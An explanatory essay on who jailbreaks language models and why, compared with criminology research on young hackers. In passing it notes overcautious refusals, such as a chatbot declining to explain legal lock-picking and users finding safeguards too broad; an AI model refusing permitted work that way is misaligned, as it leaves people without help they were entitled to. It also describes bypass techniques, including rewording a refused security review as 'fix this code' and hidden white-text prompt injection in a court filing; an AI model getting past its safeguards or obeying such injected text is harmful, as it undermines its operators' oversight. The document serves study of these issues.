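# Who jailbreaks language models and why, in light of research on young hackers

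## What is jailbreaking, and why compare it with hacking by young people?

Jailbreaking means trying to make a language model give output that its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they reply in text or computer code to what a user types. The term jailbreaking predates these chatbots. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, describes how early iPhone owners jailbroke their phones to change the background image or install pirated software. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit, and people publicly described each new model's failures within hours of its release.

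Criminologists have studied young hackers, people aged about 10 to 24 who enter or disrupt computer systems without permission, to learn why they start, continue and stop. No criminologist seems to have studied jailbreakers in the same way, so any conclusion about jailbreakers drawn from this research is an inference. How good that inference is depends first on what jailbreakers do.

### Where refusals come from

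A refusal is a model's declining of a request, in whole or in part. The Star's *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech’s new pastime* (2023) has a mild example from the early days: ChatGPT would not explain how to pick a lock, because this "is illegal and can be used for unlawful purposes". (Lock-picking is a legal hobby in many places, so the refusal was a rough one.)

Most refusals start in training. The developer first trains the model on a large amount of text, so that it learns the statistical patterns of language, and then fine-tunes it, which means training it further so that, among other things, it avoids harmful or offensive output. After that, a chatbot should decline when someone asks how to build a bomb, an example from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). Whoever runs the chatbot can also add written instructions,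 called a system prompt, which the model receives along with the user's message and the user normally cannot see.

Systems often have separate filters as well. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar describe the usual sequence. A first filter checks the user's message and removes anything the provider does not want answered. The application combines what is left with the system prompt and passes it to the model, and a second filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it. Jailbreaking such a system means wording or framing a request so that it gets past all of these safeguards.

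Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and can stop the main model from answering. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin. A jailbreak may therefore gain the user very little. In Anthropic's scheme, a minor jailbreak only gets past the block on requests in this margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a single dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to all three.

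### Prompt injection, red teaming and unguarded models

Prompt injection is input that makes an AI application act against its designers' instructions. The attacker can type the input directly or, in indirect injection, hide it in an email, web page or document that somebody else's AI will read. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, report a case from May 2026 in which a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500). They had put white text on a white background in a petition, instructing the court's AI tool to contest the petition only superficially, but the tool detected the hidden text.

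The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" overlap considerably. According to an entry in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-security response centre, the industry body OWASP treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, and lawyers who write about "direct prompt injection" mostly mean jailbreaking. For questions about motives, the difference is who is using the model. Jailbreakers manipulate a model that they are using themselves, whereas the Brazilian lawyers targeted one that a judge was relying on.

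Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find and report its weaknesses. The term comes from war games. A red teamer's attacks can be identical to a jailbreaker's, but the two differ in their purpose and in what they do with the results. Inie and colleagues use the term more broadly. They interviewed 28 people who were publicly active in attacking language models, including a distinguished engineer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm, and concluded that all of them were red teaming, which the study defines as "non-malicious". That is a fair description of those 28, but people with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer for a recorded video call, so the study can't show that jailbreakers in general mean no harm. A more neutral term is "probing user", which covers anyone who tests a model's limits, whatever their motive.

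Finally, some people use models that have no safeguards. Kaspersky, the security company, notes that criminals can build their own systems on existing language models and leave out the restrictions. Using such a system is not jailbreaking, because there are no refusals to get around. But someone who only wants the forbidden output can get at least some of it elsewhere, so a person who spends an evening trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards may well have another motive.

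### The Fable 5 case

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Within a week of the order, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked the department for its legal authority and technical evidence (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*). The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on its protocols and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions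 on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The trigger was a jailbreak, or something the government took for one. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model that is extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos went to a few trusted partners, while Fable was the public version, with heavy safeguards against that kind of work. Researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to read the report, described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable code with known or planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. Through several manual steps, they then turned the output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris wrote that this "is not a guardrail bypass", because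 defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day.

The obvious reply, which Kahn (2026) gave in *Fix this code*, is that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to collect flaws. Moussouris's account also doesn't mention that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, which Anthropic later reported. And Anthropic, which chose Moussouris as a reader, had strong commercial reasons to want the finding to be minor. Still, Anthropic's tests are hard to dismiss, because every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The government's complaint may have been partly about the company's conduct, since a senior official in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed its response to the problem.

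The researchers were jailbreaking Fable if the word means trying to get output that a model's developer wants it to refuse, because Fable had refused one wording and they looked for another. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) also describes a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Moussouris objects that the refusal should not have been there, which is compatible with the researchers having bypassed it. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent debugging requests. This makes the definition awkward, since strictly applied it also covers a programmer who rewords such a request to get on with work.

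Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by severity. The draft criteria are how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others can find the technique. They don't include the person's reasons for using it.

### What the law forbids

Hacking is a crime in most countries. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to programs or data on a computer. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by deliberately accessing it without permission or beyond what one's permission allows. Both offences depend on whether the person has permission, and someone with a ChatGPT account has permission to type into ChatGPT.

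Someone who jailbreaks a language model usually breaks a contract. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of service of five large providers as of November 2025 in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* and found that they differ substantially. Some terms mention jailbreaking by name. For example, the social network X added a ban on "jailbreaking" effective January 15, 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

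It is unsettled whether an American jailbreaker might also be committing a crime. The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), about a police officer who looked up a record in a police database to sell it. The Supreme Court found that he broke the rules of his job but not the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because the "gates" to that part of the system were up, meaning he was allowed to enter it. Albert and colleagues tried to apply this test to chatbots and ran into the question of what counts as a separate "area" of a language model. If the user never leaves the input box, a jailbreak resembles fooling someone through a closed door into giving away a secret, which the CFAA would not cover. But other passages of the judgment suggest that obtaining "off limits" information is enough to violate the law. Albert and colleagues call the answer "far less clear" for users who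 already have access than for users with none.

Kilovaty (2024) takes a stricter view in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, arguing that content restrictions are code and that deliberately bypassing code is unauthorised access. The article compares this to an attacker entering commands into a website's input form to make its database release restricted records. The analogy seems strongest when a user extracts existing private information, such as other people's data. It is much weaker in the ordinary case, where the model writes new text that its developer did not want it to produce, though Kilovaty thinks this makes little difference. The article also accepts the legal scholar Orin Kerr's point that bypassing a "real barrier" should count as unauthorised access but bypassing a "speed bump" should not. It concedes that nobody knows which chatbot safeguards are which.

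The law is clearer in some cases. People who get into a system with somebody else's login have no permission to use it. OpenEvidence sued a rival for computer fraud on roughly those facts, alleging that the rival had used stolen medical credentials to question OpenEvidence's chatbot (Bloomberg Government, *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, 2025). What someone does with the output can also be a crime, regardless of how they got it. However, the US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research or mere breaches of a website's terms, as Robertson reported for The Verge. Albert and colleagues point out that the department could change this policy at any time and that it does not bind companies. OpenAI has already told a federal court that the New York Times "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts.

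### The comparison with young hackers

One reason for the comparison is historical. Inie and colleagues place jailbreaking in the same tradition as the hobby of breaking copy protection on games and the worm with which Robert Tappan Morris brought down the early internet in 1988, "simply to see if it could be done".

Jailbreaking and hacking also happen in similar circumstances. Jailbreaking is easy to try because it takes only a chat window and ordinary language. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 participants in which people without technical training managed it. Most hacking demands more skill, although a teenager can buy an attack from a booter, a service that knocks a website or a player's connection offline by flooding it with traffic. The model answers within seconds, so people see the result of each attempt quickly and have a reason to try again. Its refusal may also attract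 them through reactance, the urge to do something because someone has said not to.

Jailbreakers share their successes on public forums, the kind of setting that social learning theory covers. The theory holds that people learn offending, and the reasons for it, from those they associate with. Jailbreakers also don't see who might get hurt, just as intruders rarely meet the owner of the server. This distance should make it easier for them to justify breaking a rule they otherwise accept, which is called neutralization.

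The objections are serious, starting with age. The jailbreakers whom researchers have reached are largely adults. Eight of the 28 people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed had doctorates. Grosse and Ebert found that about a quarter of regular chatbot users in the UK had tried to get round a refusal, but they surveyed nobody under 18. Neither study measured how many teenagers jailbreak, since Inie and colleagues sought out the most visible people in the scene and Grosse and Ebert excluded minors by design. Still, given these findings, we can't treat jailbreaking as mainly a young person's activity until someone counts how many young people do it.

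Many jailbreaks also have no victim, unlike break-ins, which always harm at least the owner of the system. A user who gets a chatbot to swear has hurt nobody, though one who gets it to make a sexual deepfake of a classmate has hurt the classmate. A jailbreaker who says "nobody got hurt" may therefore be right, and if so, the remark shouldn't be classified as a neutralization, because there was no harm to excuse. Deterrence, which is prevention through the expected certainty, speed and severity of a penalty, is also hard to apply when there is no offence. Research on deterring hackers covers police visits, arrests and sentences, but a jailbreaker mostly risks losing an account, and can open another or switch to a different company's model. Criminologists call this displacement, which is when an activity moves to another place, tool or time after a crackdown.

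Other terms from the study of offenders need adapting for the same reason. Diversion means steering offenders, or people likely to become offenders, away from prosecution and towards legal activity. Desistance is the process of stopping offending and staying stopped. Where there is no offence, both terms can apply only loosely, perhaps to the minority who are drifting towards something worse. Procedural justice, the perceived fairness of the way an authority applies a rule, is easier to apply because it doesn't require a crime. Anthropic said in its June statement that many users had complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad, which is at least close to a complaint about procedural justice.

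## Who jailbreaks language models?

The clearest evidence on who jailbreaks language models comes from Grosse and Ebert's survey of ordinary chatbot users in the UK and Inie and colleagues' interviews with enthusiasts. The survey ran in June and July 2024, and the interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for only a few weeks. Chatbots have since gained many more users and new safeguards, so the numbers may well be different now.

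### A survey of ordinary users

Grosse and Ebert recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They started with 3,270 adults who closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and invited the 1,166 (36%) who used a chatbot at least once a week to a five-minute main survey. Some didn't finish it, and the researchers dropped others who had rushed or failed a control question. That left 906 regular users, 93% of whom used ChatGPT.

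The researchers did not use the word "jailbreak" in their questions, because people can jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the term. They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. This had never happened to 483 people, while 186 had seen it once and 165 several times. The researchers then asked those who had met a refusal whether they had ever tried to get the output anyway. Of these, 107 had not, 114 had tried once and 117 several times.

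Of the 906 users, 231 (25.5%) had tried to get round a refusal. The paper gives this share variously as a quarter, 27% and 28%. The two higher figures presumably leave out 72 people who apparently didn't answer the first question, since the answers to it add up to only 834. As a share of 834, 231 is 27.7%, which gives 27% if the decimals are cut off and 28% if it is rounded. The difference hardly matters, since Grosse and Ebert put their margin of error at 3 to 4 percentage points. Weekly users were about 36% of the adults they screened, so roughly one UK adult in ten had tried to get round a refusal by mid-2024. Less frequent users, who weren't asked the question, would add some more.

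It seems more informative to count only the 351 people who remembered a chatbot refusing them something. Of these, 231, or about two-thirds, had at some point tried to get round a refusal. This share is probably too high, because some of them went looking for refusals, and because someone who argued with a chatbot is more likely to remember the refusal than someone who accepted it. But even if the true share is half as large, trying to get round refusals is much too common to be a sign of belonging to a deviant subculture.

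Reported jailbreaking is common partly because the question was so broad. It covered anyone who had reworded a refused request, whether or not the attempt worked, the request was harmful, or the refusal was justified. Some of the requests may not have been refused at all. When asked how they had noticed the refusal, 25 people wrote that the chatbot had said it could not do the task or give the answer, which might mean that it lacked the ability. Grosse and Ebert themselves wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most cases better than "jailbreaking".

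The researchers also asked for motives, and people could pick more than one. Exploring what the chatbot can do or where its limits lie got 129 votes, entertainment got 121, and obtaining information got 120. The researchers added exploring to the list after volunteers who tried out the questionnaire suggested it.

Of the 231 people, 65 picked two motives and 38 picked all three, so nearly half had more than one reason. (The paper also says that 191 people had a single motive, but that can't be right, because the total would then be 294. The other figures leave 128.) Only 120 people picked information. The other 111, nearly half of those who tried to get round a refusal, weren't after the answer, by their own account. They wanted to amuse themselves or see what would happen, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a jailbreaker as somebody trying to extract something dangerous.

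The survey could not have found many dangerous people, though. Its list of motives did not include money, paid work, worry about AI safety or a wish to do harm, and only two people used the box for other reasons. Someone who wanted help with a crime would presumably have ticked "to obtain desired information", as would someone with an embarrassing medical question.

Men were twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking. Of the 520 men, 168 (32%) had tried it, compared with 60 of the 380 women (16%). The rate was also higher among people who rated themselves as good with chatbots, and among both the newest and the longest-term users. It was slightly higher among younger people, but that difference was not statistically significant. Grosse and Ebert then ran a regression to predict who jailbreaks from all these traits at once, and none was a significant predictor.

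The result for gender is odd, given the size of the gap. The researchers suggest this may be because some traits overlapped heavily, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. For example, people who were comfortable with technology in general were also comfortable with chatbots. The result therefore doesn't prove that gender is irrelevant.

 The safer conclusion is that none of these traits picks out jailbreakers well, since two-thirds of the men had never tried either.

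The result for age is even less informative about young hackers, because the survey included no minors and its youngest age band was 18 to 34. The data therefore cannot show whether 19-year-olds jailbreak far more often than 33-year-olds.

### Interviews with enthusiasts

Inie and colleagues recruited a very different group by approaching the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of attacks on language models, and asking each interviewee to suggest others. This produced 28 interviews and almost 27 hours of video. Besides the engineer, the artist and the cannabis farm worker, the group included a game designer, a startup founder, students, an unemployed person and a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems. Some worked for Microsoft or Google. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't men, but only four agreed to talk, so the group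 was even more male than the jailbreakers in the UK survey.

These people had no settled name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming and only two called it jailbreaking. Researchers who only asked survey respondents whether they "jailbreak" would probably miss many of them.

Most of the 28 interviewees, which the study defines as more than 14, did it for fun and in their own time. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Another described wondering whether a model would do something and then getting "trapped for an hour or two" finding out. A third interviewee couldn't get a model to write a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from Tolkien's books, and the Marvel character Drax, so they asked for a scene in which the characters talk about their inner feelings instead, and enjoyed the result more than the fight.

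Many interviewees (between 7 and 13) were also worried about the technology. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have it under control. Others worried about misinformation or automated hacking. Several doubted that rude or offensive output, which got most of the press coverage, did much damage. Some jailbroke models for work, as members of a company's red team or as researchers in the field. One interviewee hoped to join them: "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Many also mentioned the social credit they got for a good post.

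All 28 participants in the study by Inie and colleagues said they did not want to hurt anyone or break the law. Some may have been reluctant to admit otherwise, but the study also excluded anyone who keeps a jailbreak secret in order to use or sell it. The researchers recruited people who publish their attacks, then made open sharing part of the definition of the activity. Their finding that the activity is "non-malicious" therefore comes partly from how they chose participants and defined the activity.

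The recruitment also missed people at the harmless end, such as someone who rewords one request and then moves on. This probably explains why the two studies disagree about motives. In the UK survey, people were about as likely to want the information as to want fun, but Inie and colleagues don't list wanting information among their enthusiasts' main motives.

### Five kinds of jailbreaker

The evidence suggests five kinds of jailbreaker: annoyed users, hobbyists, testers, sellers and people who want help with something harmful. Nobody has tested this rough classification, and the sources allow estimates for only some of the groups.

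Annoyed users want to get something done, meet a refusal that seems silly to them, and try again. The two people who wrote in their own reasons in the UK survey fit this type. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other was sure the chatbot had misunderstood, adding "I was doing nothing wrong". At most about 120 of the 906 regular users (13%) belong here, because that is how many wanted information, and a few of those may have wanted it for bad reasons. The 114 people who had tried only once also fit fairly well, though a single attempt could just as easily come from curiosity.

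People who jailbreak language models don't necessarily oppose safeguards. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and chatbots that act as a friend or partner, found users who supported keeping sexual content away from minors. They objected when the restrictions also took away emotional support and creative writing, but this doesn't show that they tried to get around the restrictions.

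Most of the people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were hobbyists, who go looking for refusals, but the hobby extends beyond English speakers with jobs in technology. For *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) collected conversations that Korean users had with a social chatbot and posted on a forum similar to Reddit. The users were testing the chatbot, playing games with it, trying to "tame" it or steering it towards sex. The researchers turned these conversations into 609 test prompts, but we can't tell from that number how many people were involved.

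The UK survey is the better guide to the number of hobbyists. In it, 117 people had tried jailbreaking several times, and 111 had tried it for reasons other than getting information. The two groups may not be the same people, but each makes up 12% or 13% of regular users. Nearly all of them must be casual players. One of the enthusiasts thought the active scene on Twitter in the winter of 2022–23 was "maybe at most like a dozen people".

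Testers attack models because it is their job or because they have entered a competition. They include the Amazon researchers who reported the way past Fable's safeguards and the entrants in HackAPrompt, a worldwide contest with ten levels in which the aim was almost always to make a model print a set phrase. Such contests produce a lot of data on methods but little on motives, since the organisers choose the goal. Testers were rare when Inie and colleagues did their interviews, because formal red teams for language models barely existed. There are presumably many more now, but neither study gives a number.

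Neither study could have found people who sell jailbreaks, because Grosse and Ebert didn't list money as a possible motive, and Inie and colleagues recruited people who gave their methods away. So the absence of sellers from both studies isn't evidence that they are rare.

Safeguards are mainly meant for people who want harmful help, and the number of these people is just as uncertain. In the UK survey they would be hidden among the 120 who wanted information. Some of them are a danger mainly to themselves. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI responded to a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old by saying that the boy had circumvented ChatGPT's safety features and broken its terms of use. The company was arguing that it should not be liable, so it had a strong interest in describing his behaviour this way. But if the description is accurate, he was a jailbreaker under the definition used here,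 and a theory of why people break rules for fun or status explains very little about him.

Dataconomy also reports OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users discuss suicide in a given week, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. This figure can't be used to estimate jailbreaking, because discussing suicide doesn't require bypassing safeguards.

The five types classify occasions of jailbreaking better than they classify people, because one person can fit several types. Nearly half of the jailbreakers in the UK survey had more than one motive, and a user who gets past a refusal out of annoyance may find that they enjoyed it. Paid testers often do the same things as hobbyists, and some people jailbreak both for pay and as a hobby.

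The types are also hard to tell apart by their requests. Inie and colleagues list games that their interviewees played or knew of, in which the goal was to make a model give a drug recipe, suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead. A request for a drug recipe or a crime looks the same whether it comes from a hobbyist or from someone who intends to act on the answer. Grosse and Ebert suggest studying public chat logs such as WildChat, which holds a million conversations with ChatGPT, and the companies have far more. Logs would correct for bad memory and embarrassment in self-reports, and would show how often people try and how soon they give up. But researchers would still have to guess why a user sent a particular request.

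### What about teenagers?

Most American teenagers use chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) puts the share at 64%, and a survey of 3,466 people aged 13 to 17, described in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, found 60%. The child-safety nonprofit Thorn found 67% among more than 1,000 people aged 9 to 17 in 2025, according to Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence Data* (2026). Many minors could therefore have a chatbot refuse a request, but these figures don't show how they respond when it does.

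Figures on harm don't show who jailbreaks language models either. Neuroscience News reports that nearly half of the teenagers who use chatbots have come across significant harm, but a teenager can get forbidden output without trying to jailbreak the model. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, for example, one user describes telling a chatbot during a roleplay that they were underage, after which it continued to use sexual language.

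Some research that appears to be about teenagers getting round safeguards doesn't involve teenagers. Education Week (2025) covered a study in which researchers posing as teenagers found ChatGPT's safety measures easy to bypass. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) is a benchmark, a standard test for models, that uses simulated children to test a model's limits under fixed rules. They must sound like children, and must not use explicit jailbreak language or "adult-style manipulation". This is a sensible way to test whether a model is safe for a curious eight-year-old, but it doesn't show how real teenagers behave. A 15-year-old can copy an adult's prompt from TikTok, which one of the enthusiasts' accounts mentions as a place where people share attacks.

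Research on what young people do with chatbots provides more direct evidence. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes "boundary-testing play" among young users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. In one video, a user sets out to see what happens when a bully meets another bully. The study interprets such play as a way to be in control, be absurd or try out taboo subjects when little is at stake, though it doesn't claim that all of it is harmless. It compares this play to that of The Sims players who deliberately make their characters miserable. The motives sound much like those of the adult hobbyists, but provoking a fictional bully isn't the same as getting past a refusal, so this is only a hint that teenagers jailbreak for similar reasons.

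Asking minors directly about jailbreaking is difficult. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts judge chatbots, notes that children may withhold sensitive information when researchers can't guarantee confidentiality. A teenager whose parent has to approve the survey might well hesitate to admit breaking a chatbot's rules.

In *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 3,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in November and December 2025. Three questions in their questionnaire (Digital Wellness Lab, 2026) are relevant to jailbreaking. The researchers asked how often a chatbot refuses to respond, and what the teenager does when a chatbot can't or won't help, with rephrasing the request, trying a different chatbot and giving up as the options. They also asked how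 often teenagers "play and mess around" with chatbots, for example by joking or testing limits.

The report on the survey doesn't give the answers to any of the three questions. It leaves out the answers to many of the questionnaire's 93 questions, so these omissions are no reason for suspicion, even though Google sponsored the study and its lead researcher has done paid consulting for the company.

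Bickham and colleagues provide one indirect clue to how many teenagers test chatbots' limits. They write that socialising with chatbots and venting to them were the least common activities they measured. About 30% of the American teenagers did so often or almost always, as did 34% of the Brazilians and 13% of the French. If that ranking includes messing around, which means joking with chatbots or testing their limits, at least as many teenagers do that frequently, though most of it could be joking. The answers to the questions about rephrasing would be more useful, because those questions are close to what Grosse and Ebert asked adults, and the lab has already collected the answers.

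## What draws young people into hacking, and does it draw jailbreakers too?

There seem to be no published figures on why teenagers jailbreak language models, but British police have for years asked young hackers how they got started. The UK's National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime, has published two assessments of the subject, *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) and *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022).

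For the first, the agency interviewed a small number of people whom police had arrested or cautioned, according to BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*. It also drew on academic studies and on what officers had learned from many more "cease and desist" visits to people on the fringes of malicious hacking. For the second, analysts reviewed cases from police investigations and prevention work, along with reports from academics and companies. They looked at people aged 10 to 21 and concluded that the routes into hacking and the motives for it were much the same as in 2017.

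### From a video game to the school network

The usual path starts in an online game, most often on a PC. An opponent pays for a booter, a service that knocks people offline, and the player drops out of the match. Some victims are still at primary school. The player looks up what happened and learns that such services exist, often from a video and before ever visiting a hacking forum. The player then tries one. Some players go on to use booters against other people, partly for revenge and partly to win games.

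The other common way into hacking is having a social media or gaming account stolen, usually at secondary school and often by someone the victim knows. The victim works out how the thief did it, then does the same to them.

Looking things up matters in both versions. Stories of Purpose quotes the Dutch criminologist Rutger Leukfeldt, who compares a search engine to a library where each shelf leads the reader to another, until one of them is a hacker forum.

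The 2017 assessment also described people who came to hacking through cheats and "mods" (players' own alterations to a game) rather than as victims. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming Websites Influencing The Next Generation of Cybercriminals* recounts the case of a Call of Duty fan who began finding and sharing cheats for Xbox games, then moved on to hacking forums to build a reputation among other players.

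Most young people who commit these low-level offences stop, either after police contact or because they leave the group they offended with. Of 67 young people involved in booter-type attacks, eight went on to more serious computer crimes. Those who continue often target their own school next. The National Crime Agency found that many of the more skilled offenders had broken into networks to get round school or parental controls, or had tested their skills on their school.

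"Network intrusion" can sound grander than it is. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, analysed 215 reports of data breaches that insiders had caused in schools and colleges between January 2022 and August 2024. In ICO's *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025), students account for 57% of the incidents. Stolen login details account for 30%, and students were behind nearly all of those, so about half of the students' incidents came down to a password that somebody had guessed or found on a piece of paper. Only 5% of the 215 incidents involved sophisticated techniques. (Outside attacks weren't in the sample, so these figures don't show what share of all attacks on schools comes from students.)

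One of the regulator's cases looks much more like the path the agency describes. Three students in Year 11 (ages 15 to 16) used tools from the internet to break into a system with information on more than 1,400 students. They said they were interested in cyber security and wanted to test their skills. Two of them belonged to a hackers' forum.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that victims become attackers. Weulen Kranenbarg and Gonzalez-Garcia (2026), in *Cyber Offending Among Young People*, analysed a survey of 725 Dutch students on computing courses, aged 12 to 25. Students who had recently been victims of hacking, malware or similar attacks had 1.8 to 2.7 times the odds of having committed such offences themselves, depending on the type of offence. But the survey covered both over the same three months, so some of the victims may have attacked first and then suffered retaliation.

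This path doesn't apply well to jailbreaking, because nobody starts jailbreaking after someone uses a jailbreak against them. The closest equivalent to the lost match is a refusal, which annoys people but isn't an attack and gives them no opponent to take revenge on. Looking up how to do it carries over much better, since screenshots and ready-made prompts circulate the way booter videos do.

Modding, the step before any offence, is probably the closest match to jailbreaking. A modder changes a product they are allowed to use, sometimes against its maker's wishes. The National Crime Agency calls this a legal grey area, mostly a matter of copyright, and notes that some publishers ban players for modding while others provide tools for it. Jailbreakers are in a similar position, since they can lose an account for something another company might reward in a contest.

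### The typical offender, according to the police

In its 2022 assessment, the agency also sees a "realistic possibility" (a 40% to 50% chance on its own scale) that most young offenders in the UK are 13 to 17 when they first offend. Out-Law News' *Availability of hacking tools encouraging cyber crime, says NCA report* gives a firmer figure from the 2017 assessment, that 61% of hackers start before they are 16. Women and girls make up about 40% of UK gamers but under 1% of the people referred to the agency's prevention programme. About 17% of those referred for prevention or investigation between 2017 and 2020 had an autism diagnosis or reported autistic traits themselves. The agency's profile also includes high IQ, an interest in technology, isolation offline and a taste for risk online.

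This list doesn't show what causes young people to hack. For example, 72% of British 12- to 15-year-olds played games online in 2019, according to figures the agency cites, so most young hackers would be gamers even if gaming had nothing to do with hacking. The agency itself says that the vast majority of gamers never move on to crime. To show that gaming matters, researchers would have to compare hackers with similar teenagers who don't hack, which they can't do with referral records.

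The figure for autism has a similar problem. The agency compares its 17% with a rate of 1% to 2% in the general population, but the 17% includes people who described themselves as having autistic traits, while the general rate counts only diagnoses. Autistic people are also more common in computing generally. The agency accepts that the figures don't establish a link between autism and cybercrime, and suggests that the support that comes with a diagnosis may keep some people out of trouble.

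The profile of young hackers also depends on who refers them. In a sample of 188 people, nearly all of those identified by the agency's own cyber unit were using booters and similar tools, while schools and local police tended to report the more skilled ones. Most young hackers never come to anyone's attention. *Assessing the Factors Associated With the Detection of Juvenile Hacking Behaviors* reports a survey of 51,059 juveniles in which 3,733 (7.3%) said they had hacked, and only a quarter of those said that anyone had found out.

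(Estimates of how common hacking is vary a great deal with the definition. The ICO says that about 5% of 14-year-olds admit to it. Aiken, Davidson and Amann (2016), in *Youth Pathways into Cybercrime*, cite a security company's survey in which about one in four British teenagers had tried some form of it. Among the Dutch computing students, 36% reported at least one offence more advanced than guessing a password.)

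Finally, someone explaining themselves to a police officer has good reasons to say that the other player started it, or that they didn't know it was illegal. Some are surely telling the truth, since sellers advertise booters as legal testing tools. But the agency doesn't seem to know how many. In different parts of the 2022 assessment, it wrote that "some", "most" and "a minority" of the gamers who used these services didn't know they were committing a crime.

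There is little reason to expect jailbreakers to match the profile of young hackers, and on gender they clearly don't. Women made up 26% of the jailbreakers in Grosse and Ebert's UK survey. Part of the gap must come from comparing an anonymous survey with police referrals, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Curiosity and challenge

The best evidence on hackers' motives comes from adults. Marleen Weulen Kranenbarg, the Dutch criminologist who co-wrote the study of computing students, had earlier surveyed people the authorities had once suspected of a computer crime or a traditional one. Weulen Kranenbarg's summary for the Confederation of European Probation, *Cyber-offenders versus traditional offenders*, reports that curiosity and learning were the most important motives for computer crime. Hardly anyone named money, and few said they wanted to impress others or gain power. Some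 had hacked to put something right or to deliver a message.

*Cyber-Dependent Crime Versus Traditional Crime* (2021), a chapter on what appears to be the same survey, compares 268 computer offenders with 270 traditional ones. It classes the computer offenders' main motives as intrinsic, meaning that committing the crime is itself rewarding. Similar motives came up in the British interviews. The 2017 assessment, as quoted by Out-Law News, lists completing a challenge, a sense of accomplishment and proving oneself to peers among the key motivations. One man who had run booter sites told the agency, "I was driven by my curiosity", according to BBC News.

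Jailbreakers resemble hackers most in their curiosity. The UK survey and the interviews with enthusiasts showed that many jailbreakers do it to explore or for fun. Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, describes jailbreaks as a creative form of resistance to algorithms, in which people deliberately use a technology for something other than its purpose. Keturakis drew this interpretation from texts that jailbreakers share, without asking the people who wrote them, but it sounds much like how hackers have long described themselves.

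There is also reason to think that curiosity leads to rule-breaking more directly in jailbreaking than in hacking. A teenager who is curious about networks can build one at home and attack it, but someone who is curious about a chatbot's limits can only find them by testing them. Contests and models that people run on their own computers are a partial alternative, but they don't show what a particular chatbot will refuse.

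Hackers and jailbreakers may both say they were curious partly because it sounds better than "I was angry" or "I wanted the thing", which weakens the comparison between them. Curiosity is also too common to explain by itself why one curious person breaks into a server while most others don't. But jailbreaking is so common that curiosity or mild annoyance may be enough to explain it.

### The thrill of transgression

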